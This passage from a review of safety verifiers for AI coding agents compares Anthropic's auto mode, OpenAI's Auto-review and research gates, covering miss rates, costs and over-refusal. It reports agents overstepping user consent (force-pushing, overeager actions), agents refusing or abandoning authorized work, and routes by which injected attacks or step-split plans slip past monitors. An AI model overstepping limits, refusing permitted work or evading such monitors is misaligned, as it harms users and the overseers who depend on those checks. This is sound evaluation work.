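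The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that often belongs to the project. Anthropic does not let the classifier take its own rules from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could then supply its own permissions. Giving the classifier CLAUDE.md fits a little awkwardly with that precaution, since a downloaded project can include this file too.

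In newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the requests that Claude Code sends to the agent's model. Anthropic's description of the classifier's input applies to reviews that Claude Code requests separately, so a server-side review may use different input. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action.

The agent still reads hostile text that is hidden from the classifier, so a separate probe scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to anything that looks like a hijacking attempt. To succeed, an attack must get past the probe and then lead the agent to propose an action that the classifier accepts without having read the attack.

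The design also deprives the classifier of some evidence. If an agent wrote out a harmful plan and then carried it out through steps that each looked ordinary, the classifier would not see the plan. Anthropic leaves this case to separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning. The classifier covers cases in which the agent hides its reasoning but the action itself breaks a rule.

### When an agent delegates work

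Claude Code can start other agents, called subagents, and give each of them part of a task. In a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. To a classifier that takes authorization from the user's messages, whatever the main agent asked for therefore looks as if the user had authorized it.

Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still recognise that the agent chose it. The subagent's actions then go through the same tiers and rules as any others. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, because something the subagent read could have hijacked it.

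This final review is weaker than the others. By the time it happens, the subagent's actions have already run. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top, and has to decide how to interpret the warning. The defence in MasDrift handles the same problem with a fixed rule that delegated permission can only stay the same or shrink, whereas auto mode depends on the classifier detecting that an instruction exceeds what the user asked for.

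### Auto-review: a sandbox, then a reviewer

Codex relies first on its sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit them in one designated area and run local commands, but it has no network access. It requests approval to do anything outside these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, lists the typical cases: a command that needs wider permissions, a network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, a call to an outside tool that requires approval, or a visit to a new website.

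Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. If this reviewer approves, the action runs. If it denies the request, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer way or ask the user. Auto-review only changes who answers the request, so the sandbox's limits stay the same.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer received 720 requests, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the proportions depend on the task and the user's sandbox configuration.

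The reviewer receives much more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it typically gets the user's messages, the progress updates the agent shows the user, relevant tool calls with their results, and the action that needs approval. It does not get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does.

A reviewer with this information could check that "job abc123" was in the user's list. But it also reads text written by the agent and text from outside sources, both of which Anthropic removes. A shorter transcript did better in Anthropic's comparison, but that comparison tested only Anthropic's own classifier, on a small set of cases. It does not show whether a shorter transcript is also better for a reviewer that can investigate before it decides.

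The two systems treat the user's wishes in similar ways. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them. A user can also overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer examines the retry too, and can deny it again if the policy does not let users overrule that type of denial. OpenAI publishes the default policy in the open-source Codex code, and companies can replace the section that describes their own circumstances.

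It is less clear which model does the reviewing now. In April, Trębacz and colleagues named GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, and said that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user intended. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a blog post about the Codex code, describes how a developer replaced the fixed name "gpt-5.4" with the label "codex-auto-review" that month. Using a label makes it easier to change the model behind it. OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for users who sign in through ChatGPT. The results published in April may therefore describe an older reviewer.

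### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published its main results in March, for the version that used Sonnet 4.6.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 95% of the legitimate actions that the first stage flagged. Out of 10,000 legitimate actions, 850 would be falsely blocked after the first stage and 40 after the second. But the second stage also releases roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, which lowers the share stopped from 93.4% to 83%.

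The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from actions that agents really attempted, but it rests on only 52 cases, of which about 9 were missed. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The corresponding interval for the much larger sample of synthetic attempts is about 4% to 7%.

The 52 actions are not a random sample either, because they leave out any overeager action that nobody refused or flagged. Anthropic also used its set of real overeager actions to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's inputs. A system usually does somewhat better on cases used to tune it than on new ones.

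Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads and other actions that never need a verdict. If many were, the classifier's false-block rate on the actions it judges is higher than 0.4%.

In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These mistakes about consent may also help explain why misses rise in the second stage, since a model that reasons about consent has more opportunity to infer it.

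### OpenAI's error rates

Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates on real traffic and recall on test sets designed to contain violations.

| What they measured | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% | Real internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved |
| Approval across all actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% | Internal deployment |
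| Recall on overeager actions | 90.3% | Synthetic |
| Recall on prompt injection | 99.3% | Synthetic; running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data |
| Recall on MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | Whole sessions; one rejected action counts as a catch |

The 99.1% approval rate is the share of user-approved actions that auto-review also approved. Auto-review would have stopped the other 0.9%, but some of those blocks may have been correct, since Trębacz and colleagues point out that users approve commands they do not fully understand.

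The tests use synthetic violations because real ones are too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic. Synthetic cases can cover many kinds of danger, but they may be easier to recognise than an agent's plausible overreach during a real task. Recall on prompt injections falls from 99.3% to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench figure is more generous than recall on single actions, because a session counts as caught if the reviewer rejects any step in it.

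The two companies' figures measure different things. Anthropic's false-block rate for auto mode is 0.4%. Auto-review refuses 0.9% of requests at the sandbox boundary, and by that comparison auto mode appears to get in the way less than half as often. If the thousands of actions that run inside the sandbox are also counted, Auto-review refuses only 0.07% of actions, and auto mode appears to get in the way almost six times as often.

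The miss rates have the same problem. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, and OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic ones. The difference could come from the verifiers, the cases, or what each company counts as overeager. Each company also chose its own test cases and labels, and reported on its own product. A fair comparison would need both systems to judge the same actions, with the same access to the network and files.

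### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic later brought in two outside organisations and published their results in August, along with its own study of 1,053 paid testers. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and testing whether auto mode would catch them. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats related to AI safety.

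Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it the extra facts about repositories and unsaved work described above. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

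The improvement on unseen attacks is the more informative result because it suggests that the changes did more than patch the examples Apollo had shared. The 7% figure partly reflects attacks that Anthropic used to make the improvements. Anthropic also says the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. The company did not publish a new false-block rate with these results, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from blocking more actions in general.

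Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against both companies' products. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts, and every agent used the same browser connection. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. The attackers had optimized their methods against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison.

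| | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Recent Claude models, with auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% |

The first row shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. The test therefore reveals very little about what the classifier would catch if an attack did hijack the agent, though Anthropic reports the result as a success for auto mode. The results are more informative about Auto-review, because successful attacks on Codex fell by about 69% when it was on, but some of that reduction may come from the sandbox and not from the reviewer.

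Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ten runs of each scenario are not independent. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one test, the result is compatible with attempts succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) calls the evaluation independent. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, but Anthropic commissioned the work and published the comparison of its verifier with a competitor's. Anthropic also disclosed several limitations, including that the test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions and that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results appeared, which could change the results.

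Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Its engineers described the 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reading every request carefully. OpenAI cautions that Auto-review can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations, and that it examines only an agent's requests to cross a boundary.

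## What checking costs in time and money

A verifier slows an agent down because the agent must wait for a verdict before it can act. On a long task, the wait can also delay anyone who needs the result. The verifier's model uses computing power, which providers usually charge for by the number of tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes.

Human approval also causes delays, often longer ones, because an agent that asks a question at midnight may get no answer until morning. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). These users may already have been delegating more work to agents, so the verifier may not explain the whole difference.

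### Checks before execution and alongside it

Suppose an action takes time *g* to generate, *v* to check and *e* to execute. If the check must finish before the action executes, the step takes *g* + *v* + *e*. A half-second check on each action therefore adds 100 seconds to a 200-action task.

If the check runs while the agent carries on working, a legitimate step takes only *g* + *e*. But if a server deletes a branch in 0.2 seconds and the check takes 2 seconds, the verdict arrives 1.8 seconds after the branch has gone. Running checks alongside the work therefore suits reversible actions and reasoning that has not yet led to an action.

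*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The system periodically takes a snapshot of the agent's reasoning, and a language model extracts facts from it, such as which account a refund will go to. Short programs test those facts against a policy while the agent continues, except that tool calls that write something wait for the verdict. If a program finds a violation, the system discards everything the agent has written since the snapshot, and the agent resumes from the snapshot with an explanation of the error.

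In *Introducing Interwhen*, a talk about the system, Lara and Sharma instead say that checks run alongside tool calls that can be reversed. The two criteria don't quite match, because a request that only reads a web page can carry private data in its address, and nobody can take that data back once it is sent.

Running a check in parallel hides its delay but still uses computing power. On AgentSafetyBench, a set of agent safety tests, the checked agent used 7% to 32% more tokens than the unchecked one, depending on how many checks Bhat and colleagues switched on. On simulated customer support for a phone company, the agent with the fullest set of checks used 3% fewer tokens than the unchecked one, probably because early corrections saved it from unproductive reasoning.

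### The expected cost of two stages

Many verifiers use a cheap first stage to decide which actions need an expensive second one, as auto mode does. Let the first stage cost *c*₁, the second *c*₂, and let *p* be the share of actions that go on to the second stage. A share 1 − *p* costs only *c*₁, and the remaining share *p* costs *c*₁ + *c*₂. The expected cost per action is therefore

(1 − *p*) · *c*₁ + *p* · (*c*₁ + *c*₂) = *c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

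The formula works equally well for seconds, tokens or money. Anthropic describes its first stage as fast and its second as more expensive but gives no times, so the times here are invented: 0.3 seconds for the first stage and 4 seconds for the second. For *p*, the first stage's false-block rate of 8.5% on real traffic is a reasonable approximation. The average delay is then

0.3 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.64 seconds

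Sending every action straight to the second stage would take 4 seconds per action, more than six times the average for the two-stage check. With two stages, most actions take 0.3 seconds, but about one in twelve takes 4.3.

Strictly, *p* also includes the violations that the first stage flags. If 1% of actions are violations and the first stage flags 93.4% of them, *p* rises to about 9.3% and the average delay to 0.67 seconds. Violations are so rare that the first stage's false alarms still account for most of the second stage's time and expense.

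### Exemptions, cached input and smaller models

Designers can reduce this sum in several ways. The table applies some of them to the same invented times.

| Design | Sum | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages for every action | 0.3 + 0.085 × 4 | 0.64 s |
| Exempt 60% of actions, none of which the first stage would have flagged | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.085 × 4 | 0.46 s |
| Reuse cached input, so the second stage takes 3.5 s | 0.3 + 0.085 × 3.5 | 0.60 s |
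| Smaller first-stage model that takes 0.1 s and flags as many actions | 0.1 + 0.085 × 4 | 0.44 s |
| Smaller first-stage model that takes 0.1 s and flags twice as many | 0.1 + 0.17 × 4 | 0.78 s |

Exempting 60% of actions cuts the delay by less than 30%. Harmless actions such as file reads would have cleared the first stage anyway, so exempting them saves only the first stage's time. Exemptions also reduce coverage. If 5% of violations occur among exempt actions, a verifier that stops 83% of violations among the actions it checks stops only 79% of all violations.

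A language model processes its input before it generates output one token at a time, so a server can cache the results of that processing and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. Auto mode's second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing this way.

Over a long session, caching saves much more than the table shows. If each action adds 200 tokens to the transcript, a verifier without caching reads 200 tokens at the first action, 400 at the second, and so on. Over 100 actions it reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about a million tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. Exact reuse doesn't reduce accuracy, but both stages must use the same model and input. The optional model judge in Yang's AgentTrust compares the current context with the previous one block by block, so that it can evaluate only what has changed. This might occasionally reduce accuracy, because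 a new message can change the meaning of an old one.

Smaller models make each call faster, but flagging more actions can cancel the saving, as the last row of the table shows. With these times, a first stage that is 0.2 seconds faster saves no time overall once it flags an extra 5% of actions.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier that takes both caching and small models close to their limits. It checks an agent's incoming requests and outgoing responses, generates a single token, reuses the cached part of its input, and runs on a model that activates only a few billion parameters at a time. The target is to answer 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds. The measurements leave out network time and cap the input at 4,096 tokens. According to Yang, a typical coding session reaches more than 100,000 tokens, so a verifier limited to 4,096 could read only a small part of one.

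### Measured delays

Fixed rules are the fastest checks. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a time of 53 milliseconds for a check using the Open Agent Passport, a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, a program checks the request against the list, for example to see whether a payment exceeds the maximum. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) also gives the 53-millisecond figure, citing Uchibeke's system.

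The 53-millisecond figure is the median of 1,000 requests to a cloud server. Evaluating the rules took about 15 milliseconds, and the rest went to retrieving the agent's list, signing the decision and handling the web request. The figure excludes network travel time between the agent and the server, so a user would wait longer. Running the check on the local machine took 174 milliseconds because starting a separate Python process added time. Uchibeke founded the company that operates the system.

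Other rule-based checks are even faster. He and Yu report that their own prototype for managing cloud infrastructure adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds. Yang's target for AgentTrust's core rules is a median of 1 millisecond on an ordinary laptop. At these speeds, the supporting code around a rule can easily take longer to run than the rule itself.

Verifiers that use a language model take longer, and the time depends mainly on how much text they generate. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two on 277 tool-use steps by an agent running on GPT-5.5. Both verifiers ran on a single Nvidia A40 graphics processor. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, took 0.15 seconds per step and generated about 3 tokens, enough for "safe" or "unsafe". The paper's own verifier took 1.57 seconds and generated 78 tokens, which gave a decision, a reason and, where needed, a question for the user.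 The agent itself took 3.75 seconds per step, so the longer check made each step about 42% slower.

Checking can take a much smaller share of the total time when the agent's own work is slow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that reasons before it decides, using about 196 tokens and 0.6 seconds per call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted malicious instructions, the verifier ran about four times per task and took 7% of total task time.

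Verifiers add the most delay when they make several model calls or send an action back for revision. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures how long verifiers for simulated robots take over a whole task. Pure rules took almost no time, and verifiers that made one call per check took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. A debate between several models took 9.7 seconds, and a verifier that reasoned about every low-level movement took 22.8 seconds. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent running on the Qwen3-32B model took 1.88 seconds per step on its own and 6.98 seconds with a verifier that could ask for revisions. The second figure includes the time the agent spent rewriting its plan. In the worst case, the verifier added 24 seconds to a single step.

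### DreamGuard's learned risk predictor

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks actions without generating text. An unmodified 4-billion-parameter language model turns the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller network uses these to update a fixed-size summary of the session at each step, so a check late in a long session takes no more computation than one at the start.

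From this summary, the network predicts the state that would follow the proposed action and gives it two scores. One, *p*_hazard, estimates whether the action is dangerous now. The other estimates whether the session is heading towards danger, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. DreamGuard smooths the second score in two ways, as a running average *p*_run and as an average over the last few steps *p*_recent, and combines all three:

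*S* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*p*_hazard)(1 − *w*₂*p*_run)(1 − *w*₃*p*_recent)

The weights *w* set how much each score counts, and any one strong score is enough to raise *S*. DreamGuard blocks the action if *p*_hazard exceeds one threshold, holds it if *S* exceeds another, and otherwise lets it run. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using sessions they knew to be safe.

A check takes 25 milliseconds on average on one Nvidia H100 processor. The table gives simple averages over the four benchmarks on which Lin and colleagues compared the verifier with others. Each session counts as one case in the F1 scores.

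| Verifier | Time per call | F1 | Safe sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 s | 84% | 14% |
| TRACES | 0.08 s | 58% | 28% |
| PolicyGuard | 0.09 s | 56% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.22 s | 51% | 21% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 1.07 s | 57% | 20% |
| GuardAgent | 6.27 s | 64% | 31% |
| SafePred | 10.60 s | 42% | 20% |

In the last column, a safe session counts as interrupted if the verifier stops any step in it, so these per-session rates are not comparable with auto mode's rate of 0.4% per action.

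DreamGuard's best result is on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that also supplied its training data, where it interrupted 3.7% of safe sessions. The published rates for SafetyDrift are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that this was one session out of 27. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, DreamGuard interrupted 29.4% of safe sessions, while Llama Guard 4 interrupted 6.3% and had a slightly higher F1. But even without SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's average F1 is 80%, against 66% for PolicyGuard, the next best.

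### Who pays for the extra tokens

Since 7 August 2026, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens. As of that date, it planned to extend this to Enterprise customers and to people who use its models through the API or cloud platforms. Users still have to wait for the check. A provider that pays for the tokens itself also has a reason to keep its verifier cheap.

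The cost of checking in Codex is less clear. OpenAI's reviewer is itself an agent, so each review uses additional tokens. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the team had chosen, and asks whether those turns count against paid usage. The reply does not settle the question. One customer's dashboard can't show what is typical, and a turn may be short, so the number of turns is a poor guide to the cost. In production, OpenAI monitors added latency, how often the reviewer rejects requests, and how often users overrule it.

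### Whether cheaper checks are worse

In the DreamGuard comparison, the fastest verifier has the highest average F1 and the slowest has the lowest, so the results don't support a general rule that faster checks are worse. Lin and colleagues included their own system in the comparison, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere, but the other six verifiers show no clear trend between speed and F1. Design and training seem to matter more than time per call. When Lin and colleagues removed the network's running summary, the share of safe sessions interrupted on one benchmark rose from 9.8% to 73.7%.

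Within a single design, extra computation can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Auto mode's second stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets through some violations that the first stage had caught. Whether the first stage alone is worse than both together depends on which error does more harm.

Fixed rules cost little to run because people do the work of writing them beforehand. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares rules that researchers derived by hand from a policy with two model-based verifiers, on an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The rules needed no model calls and caused no false blocks in benign cases. The model-based verifiers made one model call for each proposed action that would change data, and had false-block rates of 4.3% and 8.2%. However, the rules stopped only 3 of the 232 calls they checked, so few false blocks would be expected.

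Uchibeke's results show that the effectiveness of runtime checks depends heavily on their rules. The company invited people to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, and 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy, compared with none of 879 under a restrictive one. The same software enforced both policies, but the restrictive one gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so the result is little evidence of how well a policy would work if it had to let legitimate payments through.

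Writing a policy that does both takes repeated effort. Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn the phone company's written policy into checks, which raised the agent's success rate from 32% to 42%. They then studied a few of the agent's sessions and found requirements that the policy had left out or stated loosely. One rule allowed a top-up of at most 2 gigabytes of data when the task required exactly 2. Adding checks for these requirements raised the success rate to 71%, and the agent used fewer tokens than with the first set of checks.

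## False blocks and over-refusal

When a verifier blocks legitimate work, the agent has to find another way, ask the user or give up. A user who sees this often may loosen the checks or switch them off. A verifier is over-triggering when its false blocks are frequent enough to hinder legitimate work.

### Why an action did not run

A log that records only whether an action ran doesn't show why an action didn't run. In a case adapted from AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark by Jing and colleagues, Leah works for a shop and may approve refunds of up to $100. Her agent is supposed to refund a customer $75, but the money never arrives.

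The verifier may have correctly denied the refund because the shop had withdrawn Leah's permission. If her permission was still in force and the verifier overlooked it, the denial was mistaken. Or the verifier may have produced output that the surrounding software couldn't parse. A gate that requires approval then blocks the refund, although nothing has judged it. Or the agent may never have proposed the refund, because its instructions or earlier blocks led it to expect a refusal. It might instead decline the task or ask Leah to confirm what she has already approved.

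Fixing a mistaken denial requires better judgement or better information about permissions, while fixing an unreadable verdict requires a change to the output format. Neither fix helps when the agent holds back without being blocked. The verifier's false-block rate also leaves out these cases, because the agent never submitted an action to the verifier.

Written security rules can make an agent refuse harmless tasks. *SkillShield* (2026) added such rules to the instructions of six language models and counted how often the models refused 731 harmless programming tasks on safety grounds. The refusal rate was at most 0.68% in 32 of 36 configurations, but it reached 16.3% in one. The rules in that configuration came from records of past failures and described warning signs so broadly that ordinary tasks could match them. The same model refused 0.27% of the tasks when its rules mostly named specific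 dangerous commands. The test covered only the model's first reply, so it would not count an agent that started a task and gave up later.

Agents sometimes give up after a block. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared a coding agent's behaviour with and without 15 learned guardrails. The guardrails made 129 runs safer, 100 of them without any loss of legitimate work. In 55 runs, however, the agent left some legitimate work unfinished that it could have completed. The study does not show that the agent expected a block, which would be hard to establish from behaviour alone.

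### From chat benchmarks to agent benchmarks

Researchers first measured over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, in chatbots. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) uses safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a running computer process. OR-Bench extended the idea to a much larger set of harmless requests. Both benchmarks grade a single written reply, which reveals little about an agent that agrees to a task and then avoids a necessary step. AgentHarm (2025) paired malicious multi-step tasks with benign ones, but the tasks in a pair could differ in several ways. An agent that fails the benign task may be too cautious or not capable enough.

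Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tried to separate these causes by writing four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow. One is plainly harmless, one is plainly harmful, one sounds alarming but is authorized, and one looks routine but includes a forbidden step. They tested 17 configurations on 1,000 sets of four. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Model | Alarming but authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
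|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the tasks, but it may have attempted some of the other 71.3% and got them wrong rather than refusing them. Still, the two Qwen rows suggest that caution explains most of the failures, at least for that model. The uncensored version has the same number of parameters and completed 90.2% of the tasks, so a model of that size can do most of them. It also handled far fewer of the forbidden tasks safely.

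These rates probably overstate how often agents refuse in ordinary work. The model that wrote the authorized tasks had instructions to add suspicious or alarming language, and language models also simulated the tools and graded the results.

Adding a gate can make an overcautious agent complete even less authorized work. Yang and colleagues put GuardAgent, a system that writes and runs code to check each tool call, around GPT-5.5. Completion of the authorized tasks fell from 28.7% to 18.2%, while safety on the forbidden tasks rose from 99.5% to 99.9%. A gate can only stop actions, so it cannot recover work that the agent refuses to start. Yang and colleagues also tested a small model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent chooses an action. This raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 57.8% with no loss of safety on the forbidden tasks, although its safety score over all four versions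 fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in conversations that averaged about 15 turns, and found a different pattern from the trade-off between safety and usefulness that the Qwen comparison might suggest. It graded legitimate and prohibited requests separately, and excluded conversations that ended because a tool or the test environment failed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both unsafe completions (2%) and over-refusal (7%), while Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both (58% and 33%). Making a given model more cautious may exchange one error for the other, but a model that better distinguishes legitimate from prohibited requests can make fewer of both.

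Verifiers also flag behavior that looks alarming but isn't a violation. *StepGuard* examined 307 of its verifier's false positives. In 43.6% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose, and in another 25.7% it had encountered something suspicious but handled it safely.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

As the invented counts earlier showed, most of an accurate verifier's blocks can be mistaken if violations are rare. Suppose a verifier judges 10,000 actions, of which 20 are violations. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable one. With auto mode's published error rates, 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses, the verifier blocks

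0.004 × 9,980 ≈ 40 legitimate actions and 0.83 × 20 ≈ 17 violations.

About 70% of its blocks are therefore mistaken. The result depends heavily on how common violations are.

| Violations among 10,000 actions | Legitimate actions blocked | Violations blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| 20 | 40 | 17 | 71% |
| 48 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 32% |

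The number of false blocks hardly changes from row to row, so training an agent to behave better increases the share of blocks that are false.

Long sessions also make a false block more likely. If the verifier judges 200 legitimate actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

False blocks probably aren't independent. If the verifier has no information that a company's storage server is trusted, it may block every upload to that server. An agent that tries a similar command after a false block may also be blocked again for the same reason. False blocks would then cluster in a few sessions. The average would still be 0.8 per 200-action session, but if affected sessions have four each, only 20% of sessions have any.

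Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial by auto mode's classifier. False blocks alone would produce that figure if they were independent and sessions averaged about 26 judged actions, or if they were clustered and sessions were longer. Anthropic presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but supporting that claim would require knowing how many of the denials were correct, which the figure does not show.

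### One operation under different permissions

AuthorizationPairs tests whether verifiers can tell legitimate actions from forbidden ones when only the permission differs. Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each with a single operation such as a refund, a software release or a change to a patient's record. Each scenario has four contexts with the same operation and policy but different evidence of permission, so that the operation is legitimate in two and forbidden in two. A verifier that always allows or always blocks is therefore right half the time.

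Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts and all agreed on 186. If the verifier approves an operation, the operation runs in a local test environment, and separate checks confirm the effect, for example by reading the account balance. If the verifier outputs anything else, the operation does not run. The main test uses 40 of the scenarios, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests.

| Verifier | Lawful requests stopped (of 80) | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | Unreadable verdicts (of 160) |
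|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 11 | 17 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 34 | 47 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 4 | 58 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard, the content filter mentioned earlier, served as a control. It made no false blocks, but only because it allowed almost everything. PolicyGuard did badly on both counts, blocking 34 lawful requests and allowing 47 forbidden ones.

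The two perfect scores suggest that the scenarios were too easy for the strongest verifiers. Jing and colleagues therefore added 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that compute permissions from formal rules and can supply the right answers. Qwen3.5-27B made one wrong approval and ten false denials. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. One of the requests it denied was from Diana, who asked to view an expense claim she had submitted. Safeguard missed that, under the policy, anyone who submits a claim may edit it, and anyone who may edit it may view it.

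### Blocks that came from unreadable verdicts

Jing and colleagues also varied how they asked for the verdict. In one version, called structured review, the verifier had to list the policy's requirements, its own findings, its evidence and its decision in a fixed data format. With Qwen3.5-9B as the verifier, no forbidden request got through in the first run.

The verifier stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but it let through only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. Of its 160 verdicts, 125 were unreadable, nearly all because of syntax errors, and each of these counted as a block. It denied only 22 of the forbidden requests, and the other 58 were blocked because their verdicts were unreadable.

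The remedy was to restrict the model's output to the required format. The instructions stayed the same, and the restriction contained no information about permissions. All 160 verdicts became readable, 71 lawful requests went through, and the verifier still stopped every forbidden one. Both versions would have scored perfectly on an evaluation that counted only forbidden requests.

Readable verdicts can also reveal mistakes that format failures had hidden. Jing and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with some randomness in the model's answers. The restricted format again made every verdict readable, but in one run six forbidden requests got through, compared with one under the faulty format.

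A change to the verifier can also cause new false blocks while raising the total number of lawful requests completed. In the first run, a version that asked only for a decision completed 60 lawful requests, and the restricted structured review completed 71. The structured review completed 13 requests that the other version did not, but failed to complete 2 that the other version did, including Leah's refund. A shop that depends on such refunds would be worse off with the structured review despite its higher total. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change to the verifier that stops one of them.

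### Adding a second reviewer

A designer who worries about misses may add another verifier and require both to approve. Jing and colleagues calculated the results of doing this from the verdicts three models had already given on the 1,215 formal requests.

| Reviewers that must all approve | Wrong approvals (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
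| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

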